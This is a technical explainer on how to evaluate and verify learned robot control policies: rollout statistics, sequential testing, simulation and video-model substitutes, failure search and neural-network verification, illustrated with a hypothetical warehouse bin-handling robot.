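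Two-armed robots attempted eight physical tasks, from putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple. Each policy had 50 physical rollouts per task in each condition. In the first condition, the robot and objects were familiar. In the others, the policy ran on a robot station missing from that task's training data, or faced unfamiliar objects and clutter. The results cover 1,800 physical rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

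The team divided the physical rollouts into bundles. Within a bundle, each policy ran once from the same starting arrangement, in random order, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was running. To recreate the arrangement, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a reference image laid over it. People who had not run the trials later rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts, including some from earlier rounds. They found discrepancies in 2.3% of the success verdicts and 6.3% of the answers to more detailed questions.

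A scoring error of 2.3% matters little when policies succeed about half the time, the difficulty the team aimed for. In the packing bay it would ruin the test, because false drops alone could exceed the 0.5% that the requirement allows. A dropped bin is easier to judge than a badly sliced apple, but testers should still check every verdict against the video and the gripper's force readings.

On average, the large models with further training beat the single-task policies, both in familiar conditions and under distribution shift. They matched the single-task policies' performance with a fifth to a third of the task data. On the task of setting a breakfast table, a large model given 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them. Large models without the further training had no consistent advantage.

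The results for individual tasks were less clear. With 50 rollouts per policy, the team could distinguish the success rates of the two kinds of policy on only two of the five long physical tasks. When it measured the share of steps completed instead, it could distinguish them on four. Many of the effects were visible only because the samples were larger than usual, and the team warns that "there is significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

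The team reports two weaknesses in its study. The intervals apply to the particular policies it trained, and training them again might give different results. After the trials, the researchers also discovered that their software had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect in simulation and found that it was small in familiar conditions.

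### Stopping a comparison early

A fixed 50 rollouts per policy is more than testers need when two policies differ greatly, but too few when they perform similarly. Testers could save time by checking the results as they come in and stopping once one policy is clearly ahead, provided they use a sequential test, which accounts for the repeated checks. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check raises the chance of mistaking a lucky lead for a real difference.

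Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE. The testers keep a running total of the evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, one by the new policy and one by the old, they update it:

X ← X × (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)).

Each *r* is a rollout's result on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much one pair can change the total. The method adjusts ξ during the test, using only earlier pairs. The testers stop and conclude that the new policy is better when X reaches 1/α, where α is the risk of a false conclusion, which they set before testing. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. If they reach their trial limit first, they stop without a conclusion.

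In a simplified example, ξ is fixed at 0.5. A pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it, and a pair with equal results leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss raise X to 25.6, which is enough to stop. If the new policy is no better, X does not tend to grow, and Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of X ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the testers check it.

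Snyder and colleagues tried the method on Toyota's rollouts. The largest reduction was in simulation, with rollouts scored by partial credit, meaning the share of steps completed. N-SCORE used 598 rollouts instead of the 2,000 a fixed design would have used, a reduction of about 70%. On physical robots, sequential methods used about 45% fewer rollouts with partial credit, but only 16% to 25% fewer with plain success or failure. Partial credit helps because it distinguishes a policy that nearly finishes from one that never moves, both of which would otherwise score zero.

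The guarantee depends on independent trials and covers only which policy is better. The packing bay's operator could use N-SCORE to choose between two vendors' policies, but would still need the 598 moves to show that the chosen policy drops few enough bins.

### How a success rate can mislead

Training software periodically saves copies of a policy, called checkpoints, and developers often test several and report the best. *SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a wearable device for recording demonstrations, tested three checkpoints in 20 physical rollouts each and reported the highest score. The paper states that its uncertainty intervals do not account for this choice. Reporting the highest score can substantially overstate a policy's success rate. If all three checkpoints had a true success rate of 70%, the highest of their scores would average almost 79%. Developers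 can avoid the problem by always using the last checkpoint, as in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), or by choosing the best and then testing it again in new rollouts.

Training involves chance, because the software starts from random values and shuffles the data. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports training the same vision-language-action model four times on 50 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The resulting policies succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 rollouts on a low-cost arm. They differed mostly in whether the arm started moving at all. A success rate therefore applies only to the policy that was tested. The bin robot's test result covers version 1.0 as installed, but not another policy that the vendor trains from the same recipe.

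A hundred rollouts with the same blue bin give a fairly precise success rate for that bin, but almost no information about bins with stiffer handles or a smoother finish. The strength of a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects were tested. Abuelsamen calculates that a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 93 objects. In his survey, 40 papers reported how many unfamiliar objects they tested, and half of those tested ten or fewer.

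Changing the criterion after a test can turn a failure into a pass. Abuelsamen mentions a paper whose success rates differed by nearly 20 points between two sets of thresholds applied to the same rollouts. In the packing bay, the robot might drop one bin in 598 moves, with the bin landing upright and nothing broken. If the testers then decide that this drop doesn't count, they will record no drops and the robot will pass a test it had failed.

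Repeated trials may also provide less information than the same number of independent trials. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous running. For example, a robot might make 600 moves in 30 sessions of 20, with a slightly misaligned camera or a worn gripper pad affecting a whole session. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per session and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same session. If ρ were 0.1, the 600 moves would provide about as much information as 207 independent ones. A test with no drops would then rule out only drop rates above about 1 in 70. Spreading the moves over more days, shifts and operators helps more than adding moves to each session.

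### Harm too rare to count

The second requirement for the bin robot is that its stop function must have fewer than 1 dangerous failure per million operating hours. By the same arithmetic, using hours instead of moves, showing this would take about 3 million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for a single robot running day and night, or about 750 years at the bay's 4,000 hours a year.

Using many robots shortens the wait, but even a substantial fleet falls far short of the hours needed. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation and works in nine customer facilities. Even if nothing serious had happened in those hours, they would only rule out rates above about 1 serious event in 22,000 hours, which is about 46 times too weak to show a rate below one per million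 hours. The models before the new Digit 5 also had to work behind physical barriers, so their hours are poor evidence about working beside people. Combining hours from different sites is also a problem because the conditions differ.

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies tested together would run for 114 years before one failed. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for fewer than one failure in 10 million hours. The stop function needs only moderate reliability by that definition, but this makes no practical difference for a single packing bay.

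Testing faster than real time can help when the system has to act only occasionally. Suppose, for illustration, that someone comes within 1.5 metres of the arm once an hour, and that each dangerous failure means one missed stop. The testers could then stage approaches instead of waiting for them, but they would need about 3 million. At one a minute, day and night, that would take more than five years. The staged approaches would also have to resemble how people really approach the arm.

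Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at the problem from the other direction and worked out what a long run without failures does justify. For an observer with no prior opinion about the system, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* after a failure-free time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance that it will run as long again is therefore one half. After a faultless year of 4,000 hours, the bin robot's stop function would have an even chance of a second faultless year, and only about a 0.4% chance of lasting a million hours. An observer who ended up confident of a million hours would have needed to be nearly that confident before the test began.

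Finding and fixing faults during testing has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that, for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it had not. This problem is probably worse for a learned policy, because retraining to correct one mistake can change the robot's behaviour in unrelated situations.

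Engineers know more about a system than its test results, including who built it, by what method, and how similar products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this knowledge should count, but show that it adds less than one might hope. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds at 11 in 12. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far higher than one in a million, and the estimate assumes that the new system is like the earlier ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

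Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the whole installation so that no complex software has to be that reliable. A small, separate safety subsystem is easier to analyse than a system that does everything. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. In the packing bay, a learned policy with millions of parameters is the least suitable component to support a claim of one failure in a million hours.

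Physical testing can still establish the drop rate, because a drop limit of 1 in 200 can be checked with a practical number of trials. It can also support modest claims about stopping. If the robot stops in time in all 300 staged approaches, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 under those conditions. They can also measure how long the arm takes to stop with a full 12 kg bin, to check the half-second figure on which the 1.5-metre distance depends. Testing can refute a claim much faster than it can confirm one. If the stop function met its limit, the chance of a dangerous failure in the first 1,000 hours would be about 0.1%, so even one such failure in that time would be a strong reason to stop the robot and look for the cause.

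## Adding evidence from simulation and recorded data

Physical tests are slow, and some, such as having a packer crouch under a moving 12 kg bin, are too dangerous to run. Testers can gather more evidence without moving the robot by using a physics simulator, a learned video model that predicts what the robot's cameras will see, or recorded demonstrations.

How accurate the substitute must be depends on what the testers use it for. Suppose three versions of the bin robot's policy complete 70%, 80% and 90% of their moves in the bay, but 40%, 50% and 60% in a simulator. The simulator ranks the versions correctly, so a developer could use it to choose one. An operator who took its figures as success rates in the bay would underestimate each version by 30 percentage points. Someone looking for failures may not need the ranking or the success rates to be right, as long as the simulator shows the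 kinds of failure that would happen in the bay.

### Physics simulators

A physics simulator holds a model of the robot and its surroundings, including shapes, masses and friction. Many times a second, it calculates the forces, moves everything accordingly and draws the images the robot's cameras would capture. The policy receives those images and outputs the robot's next movement, as it would on the real robot.

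Copying a real workplace in simulation takes a lot of work. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues did it for one robot arm on a table. They aligned the simulated arm and cameras with the real ones, scanned the background, and made 3D models of about 120 objects from single photographs. They then adjusted the lighting until the policy performed as well as possible in simulation, which is one reason not to assume that a simulated success rate matches the real one.

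Contact is especially hard to simulate. Abuelsamen notes that even in theory, the equations for a rod sliding on rough ground have no consistent solution for some positions and several for others. Simulators solve contact approximately, so objects that should only touch sink into each other slightly, by an amount that depends on a chosen softness setting.

In the packing bay, the friction between the gripper pads and the plastic largely determines whether a bin slips. If the simulated pads grip slightly better than the worn real ones, the simulated robot may never drop a bin, and its drop rate would be wrong even if the rest of the simulation looked accurate.

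Soft objects are harder to simulate because the simulator also has to calculate how they bend. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) adjusts a soft-body model until it moves like the real object in recorded videos. This helps with objects that someone has filmed, but a packing bay may receive a new kind of bag every week that no one has filmed yet.

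### Video models that predict what the robot will see

Developers train a video model on a large collection of videos and then on recordings of robots, so it doesn't need a list of shapes and friction values. Given the current camera images and the robot's intended movements, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the cycle repeats.

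In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the company's Veo video generator to a two-armed robot with four cameras. The team compared the model's predictions with the results of more than 1,600 physical trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The model ranked the versions accurately under familiar conditions, but its predicted success rates were too low.

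The team found that contact with small objects remained difficult to simulate. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Each simulated attempt lasted only 8 seconds, whereas the bin robot makes 50 moves an hour, which gives it 72 seconds for each move.

Other video models make tasks look too easy. *ProWorld* (2026) describes how a model can turn a missed grasp into a successful lift, which hides the failure and inflates the success rate. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) overestimated the policies' progress. In *MiraBench* (2026), researchers introduced changes that should have made the robot fail. One model still showed success in 60% of about 30 clips, while another never did.

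Better training can reduce the error. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports cutting the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although it compared the predictions with results from a physics simulator, not real robots. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the error in general, because *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found both overestimates and underestimates, depending on the model and the part of the task.

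Papers on video models often report high correlations with physical results. *ProWorld* reports 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated in the same 90 physical sessions. In the latter experiment, the model was given the starting image and the movements from each session. This tested whether the model could predict the results of known movements, but not how a policy would respond to the model's slightly wrong images.

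A high correlation may not hold for a new policy either. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulation. If the bin robot's vendor changes the policy's design, the vendor should repeat some of the physical comparisons before relying on the old correlation.

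### Scoring a policy against recorded demonstrations

Developers can also score a policy without simulation. They set aside some demonstrations, give the policy the recorded images, and measure the difference between its movements and the demonstrator's, usually as the squared error ‖â − a‖², where *a* is the demonstrator's movement and *â* is the policy's.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why this error often ranks policies poorly. A gripper has to line up precisely with a bottle to pick it up, but can then carry it along a high or low path. Carrying takes up much of the recording, so harmless differences in the path can outweigh errors in the brief grasp that decides whether the robot succeeds. When the researchers compared five policies trained on different amounts of data, those with larger errors tended to succeed more often.

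Their revised measure counts errors only during critical intervals, such as grasping or fine alignment. An AI agent watches each recording and marks these intervals. The measure also combines the policy's overlapping predictions as the running robot would, and it tolerates small differences in timing. The error at a critical moment *t* is

e_t = min over P of (1/|P|) Σ ‖â_{t,p} − a_{t,q}‖², summed over the pairs (p, q) in P.

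Here P is a way of matching the policy's next few movements to the demonstrator's, in order and with only a small shift in time. The policy's score is the median of these errors over all critical moments.

Huang and colleagues tested the measure on 27 versions of robot policies, using 49 simulated tasks from Toyota's study. Since a lower error should go with a higher success rate, a perfect rank correlation would be −1. The revised measure reached −0.87, compared with −0.61 for the ordinary error. The version ranked best by the revised measure also had the highest success rate, 42.5 percentage points above that of the version with the lowest ordinary error.

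Those correlations are with simulated success rates. The physical tests were smaller, with four policies for each of four tasks, and their results were mixed. The researchers compared the policies' physical rollouts and rated the policies using the Elo system from chess. The table shows the rank correlations between error and rating.

| Task | New surroundings, ordinary error | New surroundings, revised | New objects, ordinary error | New objects, revised |
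|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water | −0.80 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Arrange a computer mouse | −0.80 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Fold a towel | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Unplug | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.80 | −0.60 |

The revised measure did better in five of the eight comparisons, equally well in two and worse in one. With only four policies, a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect, so no single −1.00 is strong evidence. The results were less consistent for towel folding and unplugging, where different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations. A policy can then score poorly only because it learned another person's style.

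Recorded demonstrations can't show what happens after a wrong movement, and measuring squared error against them may penalise a sound method that no demonstrator used. The bin robot's vendor could still use this measure to choose which of ten retrained versions to test physically, but not to check the drop requirement, because there is no fixed conversion from squared error to drops per 200 moves.

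### Searching for failures

Random sampling rarely produces the worst situations, so testers also search for them deliberately. This search, called red teaming, can be useful even when the simulator's success rates are wrong, because testers can check each suspected failure on the real robot.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for failures without running the policy through a whole task. It starts with camera images from the beginning of ordinary attempts. An image editor changes one thing in each image, such as the lighting, the tabletop colour or the presence of a person, and a second AI model rejects poor edits. The method then measures how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image is from its representations of ordinary images, and flags the edited image if the distance is too large.

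The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged matches the policy's ordinary failure rate. They then predict the success rate under each changed condition as

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged.

More than 500 physical trials tested these predictions for two grasping policies under twelve changed conditions. The rank correlations between predicted and actual success were 0.8 and 0.7, and the predicted rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points. In one case, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. Retraining on additional demonstrations from the three conditions with the lowest predicted success raised success under those conditions two- to sevenfold.

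The method only works for changes that are visible in a camera image. A closed box looks the same whether it contains shirts or a motor, so an edited image cannot reveal that the robot fails with heavy loads. Image editing also introduces errors, such as changing the lighting but leaving the shadows as they were.

A video model lets testers watch the whole attempt. The Gemini Robotics Team edited scenes to add unfamiliar objects, coloured backgrounds and soft toys, then recreated them physically. Predicted and actual success rates for its best policy had a correlation of 0.86 across these kinds of change, although the predictions were again too low. The videos also showed why some attempts failed. For example, the robot reached for a banana when told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl.

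The same team looked for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes with hazards that the policy could avoid only by using both the image and the instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. The team recreated both scenes physically with props and saw the same behaviour.

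For the packing bay, testers could generate scenes with a packer crouching by the shelf, a hand between two bins or a bucket in the walkway, then repeat the worrying ones with a dummy. Because the testers chose difficult scenes, the share that go wrong would not be an accident rate. Finding no failures would also be weak evidence of safety, particularly with a video model that tends to show failures as successes.

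### Correcting simulated results with real trials

To estimate a real success rate, testers have to know how wrong the simulator is. Badithela and colleagues measure this by running some trials both physically and in simulation. Their method, SureSim, has four steps:

1. Draw a large number of starting conditions at random from the operating context.
2. Simulate the policy in all of them.
3. Choose *n* of them at random and run the physical robot in those too.
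4. Use the difference between the paired results to correct the simulated average.

If *Y* is the physical result of a trial, *f* is the simulated result and *N* is the number of additional simulated trials, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ.

The sum on the left covers the *n* paired trials, and the sum on the right covers all the simulated ones. Suppose the bin robot completes 90% of 100 physical moves and 96% of the same moves in simulation. The simulator then overestimates the success rate by 6 percentage points. If the robot completes 95% of all 10,000 simulated moves, the corrected estimate is 89%. On average, the correction cancels the simulator's error, however large, but a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise.

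The method also gives a confidence interval. It keeps a running total of the evidence against each possible success rate, much as N-SCORE does when comparing policies, and rules out a rate when its total reaches a threshold. The interval is valid for any number of trials if the testers draw the starting conditions at random and every result lies between known limits.

In the first experiment, a robot that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with other objects. The correlation between paired physical and simulated results was about 0.7. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, SureSim reduced the number of physical trials needed for an interval of a given width by over 25%. For a general-purpose policy on a similar task, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When the same policy started only from easier positions, the correlation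 was −0.05 and SureSim did not reduce the number of trials needed.

### How much real testing simulation can replace

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a similar correction but give the simulated results a weight, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate, a measure of how much it would vary between repeated tests, is

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × (1 − (N/(N + n)) ρ²) × Var(Y),

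where ρ is the correlation between paired results. With unlimited simulation, N/(N + n) approaches 1. If ρ is 0.7, the variance is then 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 times what it would be without simulation, so 100 physical trials do the work of 100/0.51, or about 196.

SureSim's formula does not include a weight. The table compares the two approaches, assuming unlimited simulation and equally variable physical and simulated results.

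| Correlation | Value of 100 physical trials, with the best weight | Value without a weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |

Below a correlation of 0.5, the unweighted correction is worse than ignoring the simulator. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to avoid this in the general statistical method behind SureSim, by choosing the weight from the data so that it shrinks towards zero if the predictions are useless. Choosing the weight well still requires enough paired trials. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for normally distributed data that, with n pairs, the weighted method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.13 for 60 pairs and 0.35 for 10.

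The savings in SureSim's experiments are smaller than the table suggests, probably because its intervals must be valid even for small samples. Badithela and colleagues found that the interval used in *Sim2Val* can miss the true value more often than it should when there are few paired trials. An operator who needs a guarantee may therefore have to accept a smaller saving.

The correlation varies widely between applications. For self-driving cars, Luo and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between real and simulated measurements, and the correction reduced the variance by up to 82.9%. For a four-legged robot's walking speed, the correlation was only 0.07 and the gain was negligible. The formula requires the correlation between individual trials of a single policy, so the figures of 0.95 and above for video models can't be used in it, because they compare average success rates across policies.

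Song and colleagues warn against using the same data to train the predictor and to correct it, which can invalidate the correction. If engineers adjust the simulated friction until the simulator reproduces 100 recorded moves, it will look unusually accurate on those moves, and the correction will be too small. Engineers should measure the error on new moves.

The paired and additional trials also have to come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition because they had 3D models of thousands of objects but physical copies of only about 120. In the experiment with a correlation of 0.59, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the paired objects and 0.77 for the additional ones. That difference alone would put the corrected estimate almost 5 points below the physical average, and they cannot tell from their data whether the lower figure is more accurate.

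The packing bay's drop requirement is poorly suited to this method because drops are rare. If the robot and the simulator each drop one bin in 200, the correlation is roughly the share of drops that happen in the same moves. For a correlation of 0.7, the simulator would have to reproduce seven out of ten real drops in the same moves. In SureSim's experiment without a saving, the physical robot averaged 98%, which left few failures to predict. If the bin robot makes its 598 physical moves without a drop, the testers can't calculate a correlation. They should keep the physical test and use simulation to decide which difficult conditions to add to it.

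Simulation can't show that the stop function fails less than once in a million hours either. Engineers could simulate a million hours, but they would have to know that the simulator included every failure common enough to matter, and they don't have a million hours of real operation to check it against. They can still simulate thousands of ways a person might approach the arm, at different speeds and from different directions, and then use the real machine to test the approaches that left the smallest stopping margins.

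## Proving properties of the learned controller

Engineers can simulate many approaches to the arm, but they will always leave others in between untested. Formal verification can cover a whole range of approaches at once, including rare ones, but a proof holds only for the specified model and property.

### What a verifier checks

An engineer gives the verifier a neural network N, a region P of inputs and a set Q of forbidden outputs. The verifier looks for an input x such that

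x is in P and N(x) is in Q.

A verifier proves a property of the controller by showing that no input in the set being checked violates it. If the verifier finds an input that does, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it runs out of time or its bounds are too loose, it returns "unknown".

As an illustration, suppose a tiny network sets how fast the bin robot's base turns. Its inputs, a and b, are the clear distances to the left and right, each between 0 and 1 metre. It has one layer of two ReLUs, units that replace negative values by zero, and its output y is the turning speed in radians per second:

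h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), y = h₁ + h₂.

The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible values through each layer. The difference a − b ranges from −1 (when a = 0 and b = 1) to 1 (when a = 1 and b = 0), and b − a has the same range. The ReLUs replace negative values with 0, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

These bounds already prove the property if the engineer forbids speeds above 2.5, but if the limit is 1.5, they don't settle whether it holds. They are too loose because they treat h₁ and h₂ as independent, although a − b and b − a can't both be positive. The verifier can split the problem into two cases. When a is at least b, h₂ is zero, and when a is less than b, h₁ is zero. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property. With a limit of 0.8, splitting could not prove the property, because a = 1 and b = 0 give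 a speed of 1.

The best current verifiers also combine bounds with splitting, but their bounds are linear functions of the inputs, which preserve some of the relationships between units. Large networks are hard to verify because splitting may double the number of cases for each ReLU whose input could have either sign. With 64 such ReLUs, there could be about 18 billion billion cases. Good bounds let the verifier rule out many cases at once, but no known method is fast for every network.

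### From one output to behaviour over time

A series of commands can end in a collision even if each command is within its limit, so proving that the robot stays clear of the conveyor also requires a model of how the robot moves. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states (positions and speeds, for example). The verifier bounds the commands the controller could give in those states and uses the model to calculate a set containing every state that could follow. It then repeats the calculation from the new set.

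Suppose the base is s metres from the conveyor and aims to stop 0.3 metres away. Once a second, the controller sets the approach speed to 0.5(s − 0.3), and wheel slip shifts the result by an amount w of up to 0.1 metres either way. (These figures are illustrative too.) The next distance is

s − 0.5(s − 0.3) + w = 0.5s + 0.15 + w.

If s starts anywhere between 0 and 2 metres, it will be between 0.05 and 1.25 metres a second later. The new range lies inside the old one, so every later range will too, and the base will never hit the conveyor. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use this condition in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* to certify safety for unlimited time. They also check the motion between updates, since a robot could hit an obstacle and be clear of it by the next update.

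The calculated sets usually include some states that the robot could never reach, and this excess tends to grow with each step. Even if a set overlaps a forbidden region, the robot might never go there. A failed proof is therefore not evidence of danger unless the verifier also finds a counterexample.

A barrier function can avoid the step-by-step calculation. It is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. The robot stays where h is not negative if, throughout that region,

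dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. This allows h to shrink as the robot nears the edge of the region, but ever more slowly. Since h(t) is always at least h(0)e^(−αt), it never becomes negative.

For the base, a better barrier function than distance alone is h = s − v²/(2c), where s is the distance to the conveyor, v is the approach speed and c is the strongest possible braking, so that v²/(2c) is the braking distance. Distance alone ignores speed, and a robot one centimetre from the conveyor at full speed can no longer avoid it. Under full braking, s and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant, which satisfies the condition. The verifier then has to show that the learned controller brakes hard enough whenever h is close to zero.

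For more complicated robots, developers can train a second neural network to serve as h. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* warns that such learned functions may satisfy the condition on the training examples but fail elsewhere. A verifier therefore has to check the whole region, and developers can use any counterexamples it finds in the next round of training. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods for this check rely heavily on general-purpose logic solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks.

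### How far the methods reach

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition, most recently in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

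Verification tools have become much faster. One set of cases uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

Other cases are closer to robotics or use larger networks.

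| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone's motion is stable within a stated region | 80 of 80 | About 27 seconds |
| Learned safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The safe region contains no forbidden state, and the system never leaves it | 12 of 12 | About 90 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |
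| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 | About 3.5 minutes |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes |

Six of the twelve safety certificates were wrong, which is a good reason to check a learned barrier function before trusting it.

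The VGG16 result shows that properties of a network can be proved even when it has many parameters. But each of the 18 properties concerns slight changes to a single photograph, and the network has a fairly simple structure. Robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes as often opaque to current tools. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN still could not settle 77 of their 200 cases. A vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters would be about 22 times as large as VGG16 and 40,000 times as large as those transformers.

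Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the designers of that set had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It would be sensible to confirm an important proof with a second tool. Leaving a margin in the property would also be sensible, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the robot's computer rounds its numbers.

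Tools that analyse the controller and the machine together still work with much smaller networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools tried on 12 such systems, none with more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. In the system most like the bin robot's base, a simplified wheeled robot has to avoid an obstacle for six seconds and end in a goal area. Its controller has two layers of 64 units. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones. A team that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

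Results also vary between tools. CORA took 33 seconds to analyse five seconds of drone flight, while another tool, CROWN-Reach, took 58 minutes. No tool could verify 40 seconds of a spacecraft docking manoeuvre from the full set of starting states, even though simulations suggested that the controller was correct. One move of the bin robot lasts even longer, at 72 seconds, and verifying it would also involve the difficulties of contact.

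When a proof fails, the controller can sometimes be repaired without retraining all of it. Kresse and colleagues trace the failure back to an earlier decision, change the controller's action only in the affected states and verify it again. Their method repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and driving a car in simulation, but it works only on controllers that divide their possible states into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. The requirements or training may also need to be reviewed. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building safety arguments about reinforcement learning that allows a return to earlier stages when verification finds an unmet requirement.

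### Why images and physics limit a proof

Faster verifiers would not help with properties that nobody can define exactly. To prove that the bin robot stops whenever its camera image contains a person, an engineer would have to define the set of all such images, including images of a packer crouching behind a stack of bins or a single hand between two bins. Nobody has an exact mathematical definition of that set. The image properties in the competition avoid the problem by starting from a labelled photograph and allowing small changes to it. Proving such a property would show that the network treats near-copies of one packer's photograph alike, but not that it recognises a different packer. The engineer could use a second network to decide which images contain people, but then the proof would only show that the two networks agree.

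Another approach is to calculate the camera image from a description of the scene. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a learned model that turns a physical state into an image, so that a verifier can follow whole sets of states through the camera model, controller and robot. The model only has to match the image features that the controller responds to, not every pixel.

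In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) add physical conditions such as lighting to the model's inputs, so that a proof can cover a stated range of them. They tested their verification procedure on an emergency-braking task. With greyscale images from an older camera model, it either proved safety or found a failure for every starting state, including the 38% that the best previous verifier had left unresolved. With colour images from their own model, it did so for more than 80% of starting states.

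The guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the camera model is accurate, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge. For the packing bay, the model would have to reproduce the packers' postures and clothing as well as the lighting. Physical tests would be needed to check whether it did so well enough, as with any simulator.

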